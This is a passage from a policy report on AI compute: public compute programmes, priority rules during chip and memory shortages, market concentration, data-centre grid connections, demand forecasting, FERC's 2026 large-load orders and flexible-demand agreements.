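| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 NVIDIA and 1,024 Intel chips (April 2026) | 0.5%, NVIDIA chips only | Up to £2 billion for all public compute to 2030 |
| EU AI factories | About 24,000 in the largest machine, JUPITER | 2.3% | About €500 million for JUPITER |
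| EU gigafactory (planned) | About 100,000 | 24% if they match the GB300 | A €20 billion fund for up to five |
| India | About 38,000 of various types (late 2025) | About 4%, counted as H100s | About $1.2 billion for the whole AI mission |
| Chinese city vouchers | No separate stock | – | Set by each city |

The American figure covers the hardware on Dahan and colleagues' list, which NAIRR users share with other scientists, and excludes donated cloud time. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the NAIRR pilot's capacity at about 5,000 H100s. But a single machine, Summit, provided 87.5% of that and was due to retire that October.

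Many people use these chips. NSF says the NAIRR pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that it supported 6,000 students in its first two years. NSF is now making the pilot permanent, and Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the operations centre.

The British figures come from *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament in which the minister also promises to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. The resource has since gained a newer machine, Zenith, and UKRI, the UK's research funding agency, offers beginners up to 10,000 chip-hours on Zenith and Isambard-AI. Twenty times the present number of NVIDIA chips would be about 109,000, a tenth of the number at the reference campus. The training compute of notable models has been doubling roughly every five months,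 a rate at which it grows twentyfold in less than two years.

Most researchers and start-ups need only small clusters, so comparing public compute with a frontier campus is a little unfair. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that software, skills and quick access often matter more to them than scale. The comparison matters for governments that hope to train their own frontier models, and these governments need to concentrate their awards. India did this in 2025 when it promised the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, more than twice the chip-hours budgeted for the whole British call, and enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

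### Who goes first in a shortage

When a programme has more applicants than chips, some applicants already have to wait. The British terms also let officials pause a project to make room for "urgent national requirements", with as much notice as possible. The state can easily arrange this on a machine it pays for, but it needs legal powers to get priority at a private supplier.

The main American power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept certain orders and fill them before others. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an order rated DX goes ahead of one rated DO, and both go ahead of ordinary orders. A company with a rated order passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so the priority also covers parts and materials. The Pentagon uses ratings routinely, and the first Trump administration used the act to obtain ventilators in 2020.

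President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used a different part of the act to require AI developers to report large training runs. This gave the government information but did not help it obtain chips. Priority ratings would also have limited reach over AI chips, because they bind only companies under American jurisdiction. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, and two of the three big memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean.

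Some proposals would give domestic buyers priority by placing conditions on exports. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate put it in its defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. Microsoft backed the proposal, since the largest buyers would gain most from a right to buy first, and NVIDIA opposed it. A narrower rule now in force prohibits H200 sales to China that would delay American orders.

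None of these rules produces more chips, so serving one group of buyers first makes others wait. This happened in the 2026 memory shortage, although contracts and high prices set the order rather than a government. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips competes for factory space with the memory in phones and computers. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and phone shipments to fall by about 14%. It forecasts about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.

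The reference campus has 417,000 GB300 chips, each with 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Together they hold 120 million gigabytes, as much as 15 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. Micron, the third big memory maker, has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. At that ratio, making the campus's memory takes as much factory capacity as making memory for about 45 million phones.

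Suppose AI companies have half of all memory output under contract, and a government adds a priority order for 5% of output. If the AI companies keep their half, everyone else's supply falls from 50% to 45% of output, a cut of a tenth. If the government takes its 5% from the AI companies' half, they lose a tenth of their supply and some of their data centres open late. Officials therefore have to decide who should wait, because if a priority rule specifies only who is served first, the supplier makes that choice.

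### Whether public compute reduces concentration

Supporters hope that public compute will reduce the power of a few large companies over AI. Critics reply that the money spent on it goes to those same companies. Which side is right depends on whether the companies in question are chip makers, cloud companies or model developers.

The critics are right about chips, since NVIDIA made 84% of those in the UK's AI Research Resource as of April 2026 and nearly all the newest chips on the NAIRR list. A government could favour other suppliers, and the British cluster in Cambridge uses Intel chips. But orders of a few thousand chips are too small to support a rival to NVIDIA. Davies and Vipra want governments to make such purchases part of a wider industrial strategy for compute.

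A few companies own most of the compute in the cloud market, so the way governments provide compute affects how much public money goes to those companies. A government that buys its own machine pays the chip maker once and then owes no rent to a cloud company. Money spent on credits and vouchers goes straight to cloud companies, and in a shortage it also pushes up prices. If a cloud company has 1,000 chips, all rented out at $3 an hour, a voucher that halves the price lets its holder offer up to $6 for the same outlay. Until more chips arrive, voucher holders can get compute only by outbidding other customers, and the cloud company keeps the higher price. Governments can limit that gain by fixing the rate in advance, as India does.

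NAIRR asks cloud companies to donate computing instead of paying them for it, which makes it dependent on them in a different way. By the end of March 2025, agencies had supplied resources to 266 projects and industry to 172, with some projects counted in both groups, according to Antypas. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025) describes Microsoft's offer that summer of up to $3.5 million in credits for work on drugs, materials and chip design. But the programme's lists for September 2025 and January 2026 both show Amazon's, Google's and NVIDIA's cloud offers as "on pause". In a shortage, donors have a good reason to stop giving, because paying customers want the same chips.

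The case for public compute is strongest for people who study and build models. With NAIRR's help, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. A team at Northeastern University is using NAIRR to let outsiders examine the internal computations of large models. Companies have less reason to publish such work. But the benefits still go mostly to strong institutions. According to OpenMined's *One Year In*, 69% of NAIRR requests came from the universities with the most research activity and 22% from other universities and colleges.

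This is good evidence that public compute widens access to research, but weak evidence about its effect on market power. A programme with less than 1% of the capacity of one large campus can't noticeably change the market shares of companies that own several. A start-up that succeeds using public chips will probably need a commercial cloud to serve its customers, and one of the large companies may buy the start-up. The public could keep some of the gain through equity stakes or conditions on access. The most common condition, open publication, lets everyone use the results, including the dominant companies.

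Competition law addresses market power more directly, though most of the measures are at an early stage. In July 2025, an inquiry by Britain's competition authority recommended that the authority investigate Amazon and Microsoft under powers that could lead to binding rules for their clouds. That November, the European Commission began investigating whether both companies should face the stricter duties of its Digital Markets Act. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will bar cloud companies from charging customers to switch to a rival. That will make it cheaper to leave a dominant cloud, but a customer who needs thousands of AI chips will still have to find a rival with enough to spare.

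## Forecasting demand and connecting data centres to the grid

A developer that has secured its chips still needs a grid connection. A data centre campus can be ready in about two years, but a major new substation or transmission line often takes five to ten, according to *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (Kim, Dong and Xie, 2026). Grid operators can't simply build early for every connection request, because many of the proposed data centres will never be built.

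### The steps of a connection

The developer of the 1 GW reference campus would start with the local utility, and the request would then go through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer gives the site, maximum demand and schedule, and pays a fee and deposit | Weeks |
| Study | Engineers test whether the grid can carry the load and list the upgrades it needs | About nine months in some regions, 90 days in the fastest |
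| Agreement | The developer signs for an amount of power and posts financial security | Months |
| Upgrades | The utility builds lines and substations | A year or two for small works, 5–10 years for large ones |
| Energisation | The utility switches the site on in blocks | Often several years to full load |

The grid has to keep working if any one line, transformer or power plant fails, a standard called N-1. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 800 MW, supply an area that uses 500 MW. Together they could carry another 1,100 MW, but the area has room for only 300 MW of new demand because each line must be able to carry the whole load if the other fails. The reference campus would need a third line, so that losing one would still leave 1,600 MW of capacity for 1,500 MW of demand.

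Projects wait longest for grid upgrades. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission in the United States, wants connection studies to take no more than 60 to 90 days. But even if a study took three months instead of nine, a campus that needed a power line that takes five years to build would still wait more than five years.

A developer can save time by choosing a site where the grid has spare capacity. Kim and colleagues tested a simulated Texas grid with 2,000 nodes. A 1 GW campus running steadily could connect at 193 of them, and a 2 GW campus at only 57. They assumed that a campus draws 80% of its rated power, so the number of suitable nodes would probably be lower for a campus entitled to draw its full rated power.

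Under one proposal, planners would find suitable sites in advance and publish a ranked list. A developer who chose a listed site and accepted set limits on its demand could have power in an estimated 12–18 months instead of five to eight years. Both figures are indicative, since no real project has gone through the scheme.

### Why forecasts go wrong

A connection study mainly checks whether the wires can carry the new load. Planners use a forecast of total demand to decide how many power plants a region needs. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and for Washington, DC, uses its forecast to plan transmission and to decide how much generating capacity to buy. PJM has no queue for new electricity customers, so it depends on utilities to report the data centres they expect.

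Those reports can count the same demand more than once. A developer that wants one campus may apply to five utilities to see which can connect it soonest, so 1 GW of real demand becomes 5 GW of requests. Disclosure rules can catch this. They work less well when three landowners each request power hoping to win the same tenant, because none of them has filed a duplicate, even though at most one will build.

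Other projects fail because the developer can't find a customer, chips, money or a permit. Developers of completed projects often request more power than they use, since they have little reason to risk running short. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, found that data centres drew about half the power they had requested. Sites also fill slowly because owners install chips over several years.

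PJM tightened its checks in 2026. Utilities now have to state whether each customer has a contract, and PJM (2026) required them to ask customers whether they had made duplicate requests elsewhere. To be included in the near-term years of the forecast, projects need a firm commitment, such as a service or construction agreement. Twelve utilities presented their figures in September, and PJM will publish the resulting forecast in January 2027.

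### Forecasts and measured demand

American forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the IEA projected how much energy data centres would use. Utilities forecast the highest demand they might have to meet, and the consultancy Grid Strategies added up their plans.

| Forecast | Latest measurement or estimate | Projection |
|---|---|---|
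| Berkeley Lab, US data centres (December 2024) | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |
| IEA, US data centres (April 2025) | 183 TWh in 2024 | About 426 TWh in 2030 |
| Grid Strategies' total of utility plans (November 2025) | – | About 90 GW of data centre growth by 2030 |
| PJM, data centres (2025) | – | Up to about 30 GW of growth, 2025–2030 |
| PJM, whole summer peak (January 2025) | Record of 165 GW, set in 2006 | 220 GW within 15 years |
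| ERCOT, whole peak (April 2025) | Record of 85.5 GW, set in 2023 | 218 GW in 2031 from utilities' figures, or 145 GW after ERCOT's adjustments |

The IEA's projected increase of 243 TWh a year equals 28 GW of constant demand. If data centres run at 75% of their peak on average, peak demand would rise by about 37 GW, less than half of the utilities' 90 GW. Based on market analysts' forecasts, Grid Strategies itself thought the utilities' figure was about 25 GW too high.

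The regional claims are also hard to reconcile. PJM expects to host up to 70% of future US data centres, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. If PJM's 30 GW of growth were 70% of the national total, the country would add about 43 GW, close to the IEA's figure. But the utilities' total would make PJM's share only a third. PJM's growth, its 70% share and the utilities' total therefore cannot all be right, though any two of them could be.

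PJM's *Planning* describes a long-term forecast in which summer demand rises by 70 GW from about 150 GW, or about 2.6% a year for 15 years, although the region's 2006 demand record still stood at the end of 2025. Data centres in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley", the largest cluster in the PJM region, drew about 3.6 GW at their combined peak in 2024. By September 2025, Dominion, the main local utility, had about 47 GW of data centre requests in various stages of contract, but only about a fifth of that was under full service agreements.

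This history doesn't prove that the new forecasts are too high. In 2022 American utilities expected demand to grow by only about 23 GW over five years, and three years later they expected 166 GW. A forecaster who had relied on the long period of flat demand would have missed the AI boom. The evidence supports heavily discounting early requests when forecasting demand, but not signed contracts backed by money.

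### From 10 GW of requests to expected demand

Suppose a utility has 10 GW of requests for data centres. It finds that 2 GW of the early enquiries duplicate requests elsewhere, and it estimates the chance that each remaining project will be finished. The probabilities here are illustrative:

| Stage | Requests (GW) | Without duplicates (GW) | Chance of completion | Expected capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
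| Signed service agreement | 2 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Land secured, some money paid | 2 | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Early enquiry | 6 | 4 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | – | 3.8 |

The finished sites won't draw all the power they asked for. If they use 65% of it at peak,

expected peak = 3.8 GW × 0.65 ≈ 2.5 GW

If the sites are only 60% full after three years, their peak demand will be about 1.5 GW, or 15% of the original requests.

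Small changes in the assumptions change the forecast a great deal. With 1 GW of duplicates, completion rates of 95%, 80% and 40%, and 80% use at peak, the same requests would lead to 4.4 GW of demand. With 3 GW of duplicates, completion rates of 80%, 40% and 10%, and 50% use at peak, they would lead to less than 1.4 GW.

An average can also mislead when projects are this large. If the 4 GW of early enquiries are four campuses of 1 GW each, the expected capacity is 0.8 GW, but the utility has a 41% chance of connecting no campuses, a 41% chance of connecting one and an 18% chance of connecting two or more. These odds assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. In practice they all depend on the demand for AI and the supply of chips, so a utility is more likely to see several succeed together or nearly all fail.

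### The US reform

In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system. Its proposal covered sites of 20 MW or more. Customers would have paid standard deposits and the full cost of grid upgrades, and operators would have studied new loads together with new power plants. Nearly 175 companies, states and other groups submitted more than 3,500 pages of comments, and states objected that FERC would be taking over their authority.

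On 18 June 2026, FERC issued six orders, one for each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction, preliminarily finding that their rules were inadequate. Each operator had to defend its rules or propose new ones. According to National Law Review's *FERC "Show Cause Orders" Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026), FERC expected separate orders to work faster than a national rule and carry less risk of litigation. The orders define a large load as a single site of at least 50 MW connected at high voltage, but let regions adapt the definition.

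FERC grouped its demands into five categories:

- **Applications and studies:** clear rules, stricter tests of readiness as a study proceeds, and disclosure of similar requests. Operators should also consider equipment that gets more capacity from existing lines.
- **Costs:** agreements that make large customers guarantee a minimum payment, and public data on the upgrades they cause.
- **Co-location:** rules for data centres that share a site with a power plant.
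- **Flexible customers:** new kinds of service for sites that can reduce their demand when the grid is short of capacity.
- **Nearby power plants:** quick studies of plants that serve a large load no more than two substations away.

All six operators replied with proposals between 13 and 19 November. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, picks out PJM's new review as the main change to the process, while other operators focused on flexible demand, new capacity and costs. These are the main terms for applications and studies in four of the regions:

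| Operator | Terms for large loads |
|---|---|
| ISO New England | 90-day study in most cases, $50,000 fee and $150,000 deposit, starting in June 2027 |
| PJM | One-year study of loads and power plants together, with earlier financial tests |
| MISO (central states) | $250,000 non-refundable fee, and payment for upgrades even if the customer never builds |
| SPP (Great Plains) | 90-day studies, which FERC had already accepted in January 2026 |

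The New England terms come from Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). The MISO terms come from Gayed's investor newsletter, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (2026). Howland (2026) reports in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process* that MISO had separately proposed a 120-day joint study for loads above 200 MW and new power plants in the same zone.

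PJM's plan goes furthest in considering electricity supply and demand together. A quick first screening would give developers an idea of their costs before they had to commit large sums. PJM would then study the remaining data centres and power plants in one cycle. PJM (2026) expects this to cut the process from two years to one, and has asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

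Studying a power plant and a neighbouring data centre together makes engineering sense. If each is 1 GW, most of the power never has to cross the wider grid, and the pair may need fewer new lines than either would alone. Separate studies could lead to unnecessary upgrades for both.

But a year is at least four times as long as FERC's 60 to 90 days. Projects in a shared cycle also depend on each other, so if one large campus withdraws, engineers may have to redo the results for its neighbours. Writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the plan would slow down both new power plants and customer connections. The association represents companies that want faster connections, which gives some weight to its objection to a plan meant to provide them. Whether Miller is right depends mostly on how many weak projects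 the early financial tests remove, because if most of them stay in until the main study, PJM will have a larger queue with the same problem.

### Federal and state authority

FERC regulates transmission between states and wholesale electricity sales, while states regulate retail sales. A data centre usually buys electricity from a local utility, which requests transmission service on its behalf. The June orders apply to that request.

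For a campus in Virginia, PJM's federal rules would govern the study of the transmission grid. The state would regulate the price and terms of the campus's electricity and decide which companies may sell to it. State and local authorities would decide where the campus could be built. Troutman Energy Report lists retail terms, the choice of seller, and siting and construction among the powers FERC left to the states.

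FERC applied this boundary to PJM in October 2026. PJM had proposed cutting power during shortages to large customers that had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

The division between federal and state authority over large loads may still change. FERC declined to say how far its authority extends, and one commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that "we will not hesitate" to use more of it if states act too slowly. White & Case doubts whether evidence from a national rulemaking is enough to support six separate regional findings, which gives opponents a possible argument in court.

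The orders also leave out much of the country. Many utilities in the Southeast and West don't belong to a regional operator, although FERC has kept the Energy Department's proposal open in case it wants to regulate them later, as McGuireWoods explain in *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders*. ERCOT is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction because its grid is almost entirely within Texas. Since 2025, Texas law has required large new customers to pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclose similar requests in the state.

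### Great Britain, the EU and China

Britain used to offer connections in the order that projects applied, and some customers received dates in the late 2030s. In 2025 the National Energy System Operator began removing projects that weren't ready and ranking power plants by whether they fitted the government's plan for clean electricity. By December it had cut a queue of more than 700 GW of generation and storage to 283 GW of priority projects.

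Data centres faced only the readiness test, because the clean-power plan set no limits on new demand. The queue of customers seeking connections grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. In February 2026 Ofgem, the British energy regulator, counted about 140 data centre projects seeking roughly 50 GW, more than the country's peak demand of about 45 GW. The British reform sorted generation projects well, but it needed a stronger test for customers. The government has also promised quicker connections in designated AI Growth Zones, which gives a project's location and purpose priority over its place in the queue.

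The EU leaves most connection decisions to its member states. In December 2025 the European Commission published guidance that encouraged them to move away from first-come queues and favour projects that are ready to build. Since 2024 the Netherlands has let grid companies prioritise customers that relieve congestion, provide security or meet basic needs such as housing and education. Ordinary commercial data centres don't qualify. Ireland, where data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, adopted a policy in December 2025 that requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand, on site or nearby.

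China starts by choosing where data centres should go. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, launched in 2022, designated eight national computing hubs. Four are in western and northern regions with plentiful land and power: Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. The others serve the areas around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu–Chongqing. In 2023 the government set a goal for the hubs to receive at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

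Distance prevents only some work from moving. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so it could cover the 1,600 km from Ningxia to Shanghai in 8 milliseconds. That delay matters for financial trading, but hardly at all for training a model or generating a text answer that takes several seconds.

China has found it harder to fill the new sites with useful work. By mid-2024 the hubs had more than 1.95 million standard racks, and about 63% were in use. In 2025 Reuters reported that some data centres in the west were using only 20–30% of their capacity, and that the government was planning a network to sell the surplus. The programme shows that a state can move data centres to available power, but local governments also built sites before they had customers. American utilities face the same forecasting problem, but in China the unused asset is often the data centre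 rather than the power line.

### Who gets connected first

When requests exceed the grid's capacity, officials can ration connections in four main ways:

| Method | Who goes first | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| First-come queue | The earliest applicant | Speculators and anyone who files early |
| Readiness test | Projects with land, money and contracts | Large companies with strong credit |
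| Auction | The highest bidder | Businesses that earn the most per megawatt |
| Strategic priority | Projects that serve a public goal | Sectors and companies that the government prefers |

A first-come queue is easy to run and hard to manipulate politically, and it works when applications are few and serious. But once connections become scarce, a place in the queue is valuable, so people with no plans to build have a reason to apply.

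A readiness test works only if failing it costs the applicant enough. New England's fee and deposit total $200,000 for a site of any size. If a connection would add $100 million to a site's value, and a failed applicant loses everything it paid, applying would be worthwhile with any chance of success above 0.2%. PJM already asks developers of power plants on a temporary fast track for a readiness deposit of $15,000 per megawatt, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). At that rate, the developer of a 1 GW data-centre campus would pay $15 million, and applying would be worthwhile only with a chance of success above 15%.

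The clearest evidence that payment commitments deter speculative projects comes from Ohio. The utility AEP Ohio had more than 30 GW of data centre requests when the state approved a new tariff in July 2025. The tariff required large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they signed up for, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell to 13 GW, though some of that drop may reflect serious developers moving to cheaper states. Other utilities have since taken a similar approach, and Martucci (2026), in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, reports a sharp increase in such tariffs since early 2025.

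These tests make it harder for smaller companies to compete. Amazon or Microsoft can easily post $15 million, while a start-up may have to borrow the money or rent computing capacity from them. Regulators could reduce this effect by refunding deposits when a project withdraws before it has caused other customers any expense.

An auction would remove the profit from speculation, because the grid company would collect the value of a scarce connection. But AI developers would win almost every time. If renting out a chip brings in $3 an hour and the reference campus needs 2.4 kW per chip, each kilowatt-hour produces $1.25 of revenue. An aluminium smelter that uses 14 kWh per kilogram and sells the metal at $3,000 a tonne earns about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour. These figures overstate what either could bid because they leave out the cost of chips and raw materials. Even so, the difference is large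 enough to put most factories at a disadvantage. Hospitals and new housing could not compete, so they would need a reserved share.

Strategic priority can protect essential services, as the Dutch rules do. It can also put AI first, as Britain intends to do in its growth zones, but the results then depend on how well officials choose between projects. Lobbying for strategic status costs a company less than building a power line, and officials seldom know better than developers which data centres will fill up. Priority rules are therefore easier to defend for a short list of essential services than for choosing between commercial projects. For those projects, a deposit that rises with the size of the request is a better way to find out who intends to build.

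## Faster connection in exchange for flexible demand

A developer can make room on the grid by agreeing to curtailment, which means temporarily drawing less power when the grid operator requests or orders it. A deposit can show that the developer is serious, but it doesn't make room. Most data centres ask for firm service, which promises power at all times, so planners must ensure the grid can supply the whole site at the worst hour of the year. Non-firm service lets the operator cut the site's power under agreed conditions, so the site can open before the grid has enough lines and power plants to serve it in that hour.

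### Spare capacity outside the peak

Utilities build for the highest demand they expect, which usually comes on a few very hot or very cold days. Suppose a region can reliably supply 10 GW, and its existing customers need all of it for five hours a year. With firm service, a new campus would have to wait for more supply. The table shows how much a campus would have to cut its demand to connect without waiting, if it otherwise ran at full power all year.

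| Hours a year | Existing demand (GW) | Cut by a 1 GW campus (GW) | Cut by a 2 GW campus (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 250 | 8.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8,460 | 8.0 or less | 0 | 0 |
| Energy lost in a year | – | 22 GWh (0.25%) | 197 GWh (1.1%) |

The 1 GW campus would have to reduce its demand in 50 hours of the year and draw no power in five of them. Doubling its size would increase the lost energy ninefold, because a 2 GW campus would exceed the limit in many more hours. Each campus that joins on these terms therefore adds more cuts than the one before it.

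In this example, the region has no spare power in the five worst hours, so a campus that could cut its demand by only 40% would still add 0.6 GW. It would need batteries or generators to supply that power.

### The Duke estimate and later studies

In February 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University applied this reasoning to the 22 largest US balancing authorities, which balance supply and demand in their areas. They estimated that these grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their annual energy use, and 126 GW at 1%. At the lower rate, customers would face cuts in about 85 hours a year on average. The 76 GW would cover most of the data centre growth in American utilities' plans for 2030. PJM had room for about 18 GW at 0.5%, but expected 30 GW of growth.

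The Duke researchers added a constant block of new demand to each region's past hourly demand, and cut the block whenever the total exceeded the historical peak for the season. Khanal, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Shift or curtail?*, point out that this method leaves out transmission limits, the time power plants need to start and change their output, and any new plants or lines. For connections, the most important omission is transmission limits. A region may have 1 GW to spare in all but 50 hours of the year, but a campus can't use all of it if the only line to the site has room for just 300 MW. The Duke figure is best read as an upper estimate of how much flexible demand existing power plants could serve if transmission limits are ignored.

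On a congested local network, flexible computing may add very little capacity. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (Fatima and Li, 2026) modelled a connection point with room for about 10.5 MW of computing equipment. Letting the data centre delay work and use its batteries raised that capacity by only 2.1–5.4%, whereas letting the utility switch power onto different routes raised it by about 42–45%. The modelled data centre could postpone work but not drop it, and a site that runs near full power around the clock has few quiet hours to catch up. These percentages don't apply directly to a gigawatt campus, which connects to the high-voltage grid instead. But the gain was also modest in the simulated Texas grid from the previous section, where flexible demand increased the number of suitable sites for a 2 GW campus by at most 21%.

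Chen and Zheng (2026), in *To Defer or To Shift?*, included power flows in models of a small test grid and of the western North American grid. Flexible AI demand reduced investment and operating costs by 3–21%, depending on where the data centres were, how flexible they were and how heavily other customers loaded the grid. Delaying work by more than three hours brought little further benefit. Moving it elsewhere helped most when power lines were congested. In some cases flexibility increased the amount of generating capacity worth building, because cheap new plants could then serve demand that their power could not previously reach through congested lines.

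Khanal and colleagues compared PJM with South Korea, planning power plants, storage and transmission together. They assumed that data centres could move 50% of their demand to another time or place and interrupt 20%, and that the remaining 30% was firm. Compared with a case in which all the demand was firm, this flexibility reduced power system costs by 0.8% in PJM and 0.2% in Korea in 2028. By 2038 the savings were 6.0% and 2.5%.

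About two thirds of the 2038 savings came from building less capacity for hours of shortage. PJM avoided 44 GW of gas plants, and Korea avoided 6 GW of batteries. In the PJM model without a carbon limit, 2038 emissions rose by 33% because coal plants replaced the unbuilt gas plants. In Korea's model, which included a carbon cap, data centres delayed work until midday, when solar power was plentiful. A regulator that wants a flexibility programme to lower both electricity costs and emissions would therefore need a carbon limit as well.

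### How a data centre reduces its demand

The quickest way for a data centre to reduce its demand is to limit the power each chip may draw. This slows the chip, but usually by a smaller percentage than the cut in power. Operators can also pause a training job after saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model so far, and resume from it later. They can delay work that isn't urgent, such as processing a large batch of documents, or send users' requests to another site. A site with batteries or generators can keep computing while drawing less from the grid.

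The grid operator measures only the power the site draws, so it can't tell whether the site has paused a job or started a diesel engine. The difference is considerable for the developer and the neighbours.

Field trials have shown that the software methods work on small clusters. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in London and the United States, and cites an earlier trial in Phoenix, Arizona.

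| Trial | Hardware | Reduction | Duration | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2025 | 256 chips | 25% | 3 hours | Jobs stayed within agreed service levels |
| London, emergency test | 96 chips, 130 kW | About 30% within 40 seconds | Short event | Software protected critical jobs |
| London, long test | The same 96 chips | 10–40% | 2–10 hours | Priority jobs ran at nearly full speed, others waited |
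| Virginia to Illinois | H100 clusters | 10% of live user traffic moved | A winter demand peak | Response times barely changed |

Over five days, grid engineers sent the London cluster 22 sets of instructions containing more than 200 power targets, some with no warning, and it met every one. The control software had no advance information on when jobs would start or finish, which made the test more realistic. But most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, the company that makes the software, and the cluster drew only about as much power as one GB300 rack. The 1 GW reference campus would draw about 7,700 times as much.

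The London test was also easier because the cluster ran many separate jobs, so the software could slow the lower-priority ones. A frontier training run may occupy almost a whole campus with one job. The operator can still slow or pause that job, but has no lower-priority work to slow instead.

Inference is harder to interrupt because users are waiting for answers, and it took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Moving requests to another site can help, but the second site must have idle chips and a copy of the model. The American trial moved a tenth of the traffic for a model small enough to fit on one chip. Northern Illinois and Virginia are both in the PJM region, so moving work to Illinois can relieve Virginia's power lines but not a shortage of power plants across PJM.

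Training can also move between regions. Khanal and colleagues cite a scheduler at Meta that ran about 30% of the company's training work in more than one region over 30 days. But it moved jobs from day to day to balance the use of chips, and an emergency requires a much faster response. On this evidence, a large site could probably cut about a quarter of its demand for a few hours through software alone. The complete shutdowns in the load-curve example would still need batteries, generators or a willingness to leave users without service.

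### What idle chips cost

Stopping the chips to save electricity appears to lose far more money than it saves. At $3 per chip-hour, the reference campus earns $1.25 million an hour. An hour's shutdown would save only $60,000 of electricity at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour.

The developer gains most from opening sooner. Losing 22 GWh of computing a year would cost the campus about $27.5 million in rent, less than the $30 million it earns in one day. An agreement that let the campus open one day earlier would therefore cover the revenue lost to a year of cuts. Opening a year earlier would bring in about $11 billion. These figures are revenue, not profit, and assume the campus can rent out every chip, but the gap is so large that more cautious assumptions would hardly change the conclusion.

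Developers have a strong reason to accept cuts to their power while they wait for a connection, but a much weaker one once they have firm service, unless they can delay computing work without losing it. Khanal and colleagues estimate that flexibility would save PJM's power system $5.40 in 2038 for each megawatt-hour that data centres use. For a campus using 7 TWh a year, that comes to about $38 million. Losing 30 GWh of computing, or 0.4% of the campus's annual use, would cancel that saving.

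### Agreements that let a site open early

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, offers large customers faster connection in exchange for flexible demand. According to Orrick, FERC approved SPP's Conditional High Impact Large Load Service in June 2026. A large customer can receive non-firm service for up to seven years while the utility builds the upgrades needed for firm service. That would be long enough to complete many upgrades, but not the slowest ones.

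PJM has three newer services for data centres that share a site with a power plant. With interim non-firm service, the data centre accepts interruptions until the necessary grid upgrades are ready. The other two, firm and non-firm contract demand, let it reserve a set amount of power from the grid and rely on its own plant for the rest. Under the ordinary rules, such a site would probably have to wait for all the upgrades, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) reports that FERC set terms for the three services in June 2026. That month, FERC also asked the other regional operators to develop services for flexible customers.

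Texas makes curtailment compulsory. Its Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers sites of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to order blackouts. In an emergency, ERCOT can also tell large sites with enough backup generation to switch to it or reduce their demand. The law also directs ERCOT to buy voluntary reductions before an expected shortage becomes an emergency.

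SPP's customers accept cuts in return for an earlier start. In Texas, a site must accept cuts even if it has waited for all its upgrades, so the rule protects other customers in a blackout but doesn't by itself connect anyone sooner.

### PJM's rejected plan

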